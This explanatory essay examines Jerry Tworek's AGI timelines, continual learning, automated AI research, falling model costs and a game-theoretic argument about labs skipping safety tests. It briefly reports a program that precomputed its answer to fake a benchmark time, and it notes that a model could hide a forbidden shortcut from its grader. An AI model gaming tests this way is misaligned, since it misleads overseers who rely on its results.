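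Even speed tests can be misleading. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, msuiche describes a program for another matrix calculation that passed every numerical check and recorded an excellent time. The program had done the calculation before the timer started and only looked up the answer during the timed run. *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, an MLSys abstract for a 2026 talk, concludes that very few AI-written kernels are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision.

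This makes the 30-fold figure harder to reach. Some of the ten human days in the example would be spent checking results, and a lab that runs thirty times as many experiments has far more results to check. Real use is a more realistic test than a benchmark, but it is often slower. If a lab has to wait months to see whether a change helped its users, it loses much of the time it saved by running the experiment in a day.

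### Falling costs

Tworek's complaint about slow progress may seem odd given how fast the price of AI is falling. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

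These figures measure how cheaply a model can do what an earlier model could already do, but Tworek cares about how quickly models gain new abilities. A model that answers science questions for almost nothing may still be unable to learn from its mistakes at work. The fall in cost does show that the labs' shared approach has kept producing large gains. The competition that Tworek blames for the labs' caution has probably helped lower prices, since labs that sell similar products have a strong incentive to make them cheaper.

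## When does he expect AGI, and what does he think will follow?

In January 2026, Tworek thought AGI would probably arrive by 2029. According to Stellar Moments, he said that people ten years ago would have called today's coding models AGI, but his own definition requires at least continual learning and multimodal perception.

His remark about the past is easy to believe. The most famous AI program in 2016 could only play Go, so a program that turned a paragraph of English into working software would have astonished almost anyone. Tworek reasonably raised his standard after seeing what such programs still couldn't do, but this makes his forecast hard to check, because a model with both abilities might turn out to lack a third.

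Other people in the industry think AGI is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes two who said so, without defining the term, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Astra has also done well on something close to Tworek's own test. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. That improvement fits Tworek's emphasis on learning from experience. But the preserved reasoning was presumably stored in the model's context and didn't change its weights, so Astra succeeded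 without the kind of learning he considers essential. A puzzle is much smaller than a job, though, and the model doesn't need to retain what it learned from it.

### The dated forecasts

Tworek once thought AGI might come much sooner. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview with him and his co-founder Rohan Anil, reports that in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. Stellar Moments reports that he used to bet on 2026.

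| When | What he expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (reported in August 2026) | AGI might arrive in 2025 | 机器之心 |
| January 2026 | AGI likely by 2029 | The Decoder |
| January 2026 (same interview) | AGI between 2026 and 2029 | Stellar Moments |
| January 2026 | A breakthrough in robotics, comparable to ChatGPT, in two to three years | Stellar Moments |
| January 2026 | A breakthrough in biology in three to four years | Stellar Moments |
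| January 2026 | Widespread automation of work over the coming decades | Stellar Moments |
| August 2026 | Human researchers important to AI research for at least two more years, or for only two | 许 |

The wording of the 2029 forecast varies even within The Decoder's article. The main text says Tworek thinks AGI will "likely" arrive by then, which means better than even odds, but the summary says it "could", which means only that it is possible. The main text is probably closer to what he said.

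The 2024 forecast isn't directly comparable, since someone could consistently give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2025 and a 60% chance of arriving by 2029. But Tworek also remembers being certain in 2024 that scaling RL would be enough, so his expected date seems to have slipped by a few years in about eighteen months.

According to Stellar Moments, he also argued in January that people who expected AGI within two years were extending a curve that was about to flatten. He saw progress as a series of S-curves, in which a method improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, until a new method takes over. The curve had not flattened by late 2026, when METR's time horizons and the success rates of OpenAI's agents were still rising quickly.

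Tworek expects biology to take longer than robotics because it demands more precision. He pointed out that a child of three or four can handle objects but can't do world-class biology. By his dates, the breakthrough in biology would come around 2029 or 2030, possibly after AGI. Experiments on living things take time, however clever the experimenter is. He seems to expect a similar delay in workplaces, where automation would take decades to spread even if AGI arrived by 2029.

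### Two more years, or only two?

The August forecast comes from an interview on the show MTS, in which the host asked how long people would have to stay involved in AI research. In the Chinese transcript that 许 published, Tworek says there is still some time and roughly estimates that human researchers will play an important role for at least two more years. According to the headline and summary of the same article, only two years are left. After that, according to the summary, the whole cycle from idea to tested result will run automatically.

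August 2028 is the earliest date at which human researchers might stop mattering in the first forecast, but roughly the latest in the second. The first forecast would still be correct if they mattered until 2040.

The transcript is better evidence, and the rest of the answer fits it. Tworek then said that AI researchers often joke with one another that these are the last days of their jobs, so they should work while they can and rest afterwards. Alongside that joke, "at least two years" sounds like reassurance. He then explained how poor the agents' ideas still were. The main reason for doubt is that the host then restated the prediction, and the firmer version may come from that exchange. The transcript is also a translation, so his English wording could have been looser.

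Whether his timeline shortened in 2026 also depends on the words "at least". If he said them, the August forecast fits the January one, with people staying important until August 2028 or later and AGI probably arriving by 2029. If he said that only two years were left, he was predicting full automation of research over a span he had considered too short for AGI in January. That would be a real change of mind, although about a narrower goal. The "at least" version has more support, so there is no good evidence that his timeline shortened. He made the August forecast, his latest known one, before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October.

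### Automated research and continual learning

AGI and automated AI research are different targets. An AI system could take over one profession without matching people at most intellectual tasks. It could also match an ordinary person at most tasks and still be unable to replace the best researchers.

A lab might be able to automate its research with models that can't learn on the job. Experiments produce code, logs and scores, so agents can pass on much of what they find in writing. The lab can also retrain the models. Suppose a project takes six weeks and the lab produces a new model every three months. A lesson from the first project wouldn't be in the model's weights for the second, but it could be by the third. A person learns faster than that, but a lab running hundreds of projects at once would collect far more lessons in three months than any person.

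But Tworek also complains that agents lack an experienced researcher's understanding. If that understanding comes from years of trying things and seeing them fail, models may need continual learning before they can take over from researchers.

Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about three quarters of all workdays. Even if that share reached 99%, people would still be important if they chose what the agents worked on.

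Tworek appears to want partly automated research to solve continual learning, since Core Automation's people and agents are working towards that. 机器之心 reports that he wants to build the learning method into the architecture, so that the model can absorb new experience without losing old abilities.

On this account, the most natural order is that people and agents solve continual learning together, the resulting models gain the understanding that today's agents lack, and full automation follows. The shorter version of his forecast therefore looks very ambitious, because someone would have to solve continual learning, make it work at scale and turn the result into first-rate researchers by August 2028.

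### Karpathy and Patel

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, saw the same gaps as Tworek but expected them to last much longer. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (17 October 2025), he put AGI at around 2035. According to a summary of the episode, he thought that agents lacked continual learning and multimodal understanding, and that fixing this would take a decade.

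He based this partly on his time at Tesla, where he saw how far a good demonstration can be from a finished product. Suppose a self-driving car needs help on one trip in a hundred. It will look excellent in a demonstration, but a commuter who makes two trips a day will have to help it about every 50 days. To go 14 years without needing help, the car would have to fail about a hundred times less often. Continual learning could develop the same way, with an impressive demonstration coming years before anyone can trust a model to learn from its users unsupervised.

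The difference is partly one of definition. Karpathy was using OpenAI's early definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. That is a higher standard than adding the two abilities Tworek considers missing, but he said "at least" those two, so his standard may be close to Karpathy's.

Karpathy has since become more impressed with agents. CEO OS's *Skill Issue* (2026), a set of notes on a March interview, reports that he hadn't typed a line of code since December. A program he built to run experiments on its own had also found better training settings overnight than he had found by hand with two decades of experience. This would be a good reason to bring his date forward, but a higher opinion of agents doesn't mean he has changed his forecast, and he could still think that continual learning is many years away.

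Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, centred his own June 2025 forecast on continual learning. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. His date for an AI that could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish was 2028. In December 2025 he guessed that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, putting it between 2030 and 2035, which is close to his earlier forecast.

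Patel's AGI estimate of 2032 is close to Tworek's 2029, given how uncertain both men are. Karpathy's estimate of 2035 is further from Tworek's. All three agree on the main thing that is missing, so most of their disagreement must be about how long it will take to find. Tworek has more reason than the others to expect it soon, since his company depends on finding it quickly.

### Life without necessary work

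According to 许, Tworek expects people to have no more decisive a role in AI research than they now have in chess. Computers have been better than the world champion since around the turn of the century, and nobody needs a grandmaster to find the best move. People still play, and spectators still pay to watch them. Research may not survive as well as a pastime, because its value usually lies in the result, and few people would pay for a laboratory so that a chemist could work for pleasure.

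He imagines something similar for work in general. The most bureaucratic companies would automate first, with AI taking over the job of passing information between departments. Eventually mines would run themselves, and software would fix its own bugs and add its own features. People could live like ancient Greek philosophers, meeting in the square to talk, exercising, and trying to become great in mind and body, as athletes do now without any practical need.

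The philosophers of Athens had free time partly because slaves did much of the work. Machines could do that work instead, but somebody would own them. A miner who loses his job to an automated mine gets nothing from it unless he owns a share or the government taxes the owners. If automation takes decades, as Tworek expects, many people will also spend years without a job in a society that still assumes they have one. He thinks society isn't discussing this seriously enough. According to Stellar Moments, he doesn't push his daughters to study hard or specialise, because he expects the job market to be so different, and would rather they had a happy childhood.

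Karpathy expects much less disruption. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he argued that AGI would blend into the roughly 2% annual growth of the past two and a half centuries. At that rate, people in 2060 would be about twice as rich as in 2025, which is a great improvement but probably not enough to free everyone from work.

Tworek worries most that entertainment could become more interesting than the real world, leading people to retreat into virtual reality. He calls this a human problem rather than an AI problem. It is also a commercial problem, because a company that earns more when people spend longer with its products has a reason to make them as absorbing as possible. According to The Decoder, Tworek complained when he left OpenAI that it put measures such as user growth first.

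### Alignment and extinction

In October 2025, Tworek described alignment, the task of making an AI system behave as people intend, as an RL problem. On this view, a lab decides how a model should behave, scores what it does and trains it to score higher. The method depends on accurate scoring, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut and hides it from the grader can score as well as one that followed the rules.

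Continual learning would make this harder. A lab now tests one set of weights and then releases it. If the model kept learning from its users, each company could soon have a different version, none of them quite the one the lab tested. Catastrophic forgetting might also remove a model's caution as easily as it removes an old skill. The lab would have to keep checking and correcting its models for as long as people used them.

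Tworek isn't very worried about extinction. According to Stellar Moments, he argues that no human wants humanity to die out and that capitalist incentives are entirely against killing everyone. Stellar Moments also reports that he said in his other January interview that today's risks were real but manageable and came mainly from misuse, though greater AI autonomy would change them.

Competition can make a disaster more likely even when everyone wants to avoid it, which is a problem for his argument. Suppose two labs, each worth $1 trillion, can either spend six months on extra safety tests or skip them. Each lab that skips them adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone and destroy both companies. A lab that skips them while its rival is testing also takes $50 billion of business from the rival.

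Skipping the tests adds a 1% chance that a lab loses $1 trillion, an expected cost of $10 billion. If its rival is careful, the lab still comes out $40 billion ahead. If the rival skips them too, a careful lab would lose $50 billion of business to avoid that $10 billion cost. Each lab therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. When both skip them, neither gains any business, and the chance of catastrophe rises by two percentage points. The labs are also considering only the value of the companies, not the lives of everyone else.

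This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to Stellar Moments, Tworek used the same idea to explain why labs don't explore new methods. If competition can stop labs from doing research that would benefit them all, it can also stop them from taking enough care.

Some current and former OpenAI employees seem to agree that the labs' own incentives aren't enough. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that a former safety employee blamed a culture of rapid development for raising the risk of failures. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist who once gave Tworek the chips to scale up RL, said in September that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to Constantin. In November he proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would use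 perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common metric.

Tworek could reply that Pachocki's proposal shows how much the labs want to avoid a catastrophe. But a lab that could be careful alone without falling behind its rivals wouldn't need them to accept the same limits.
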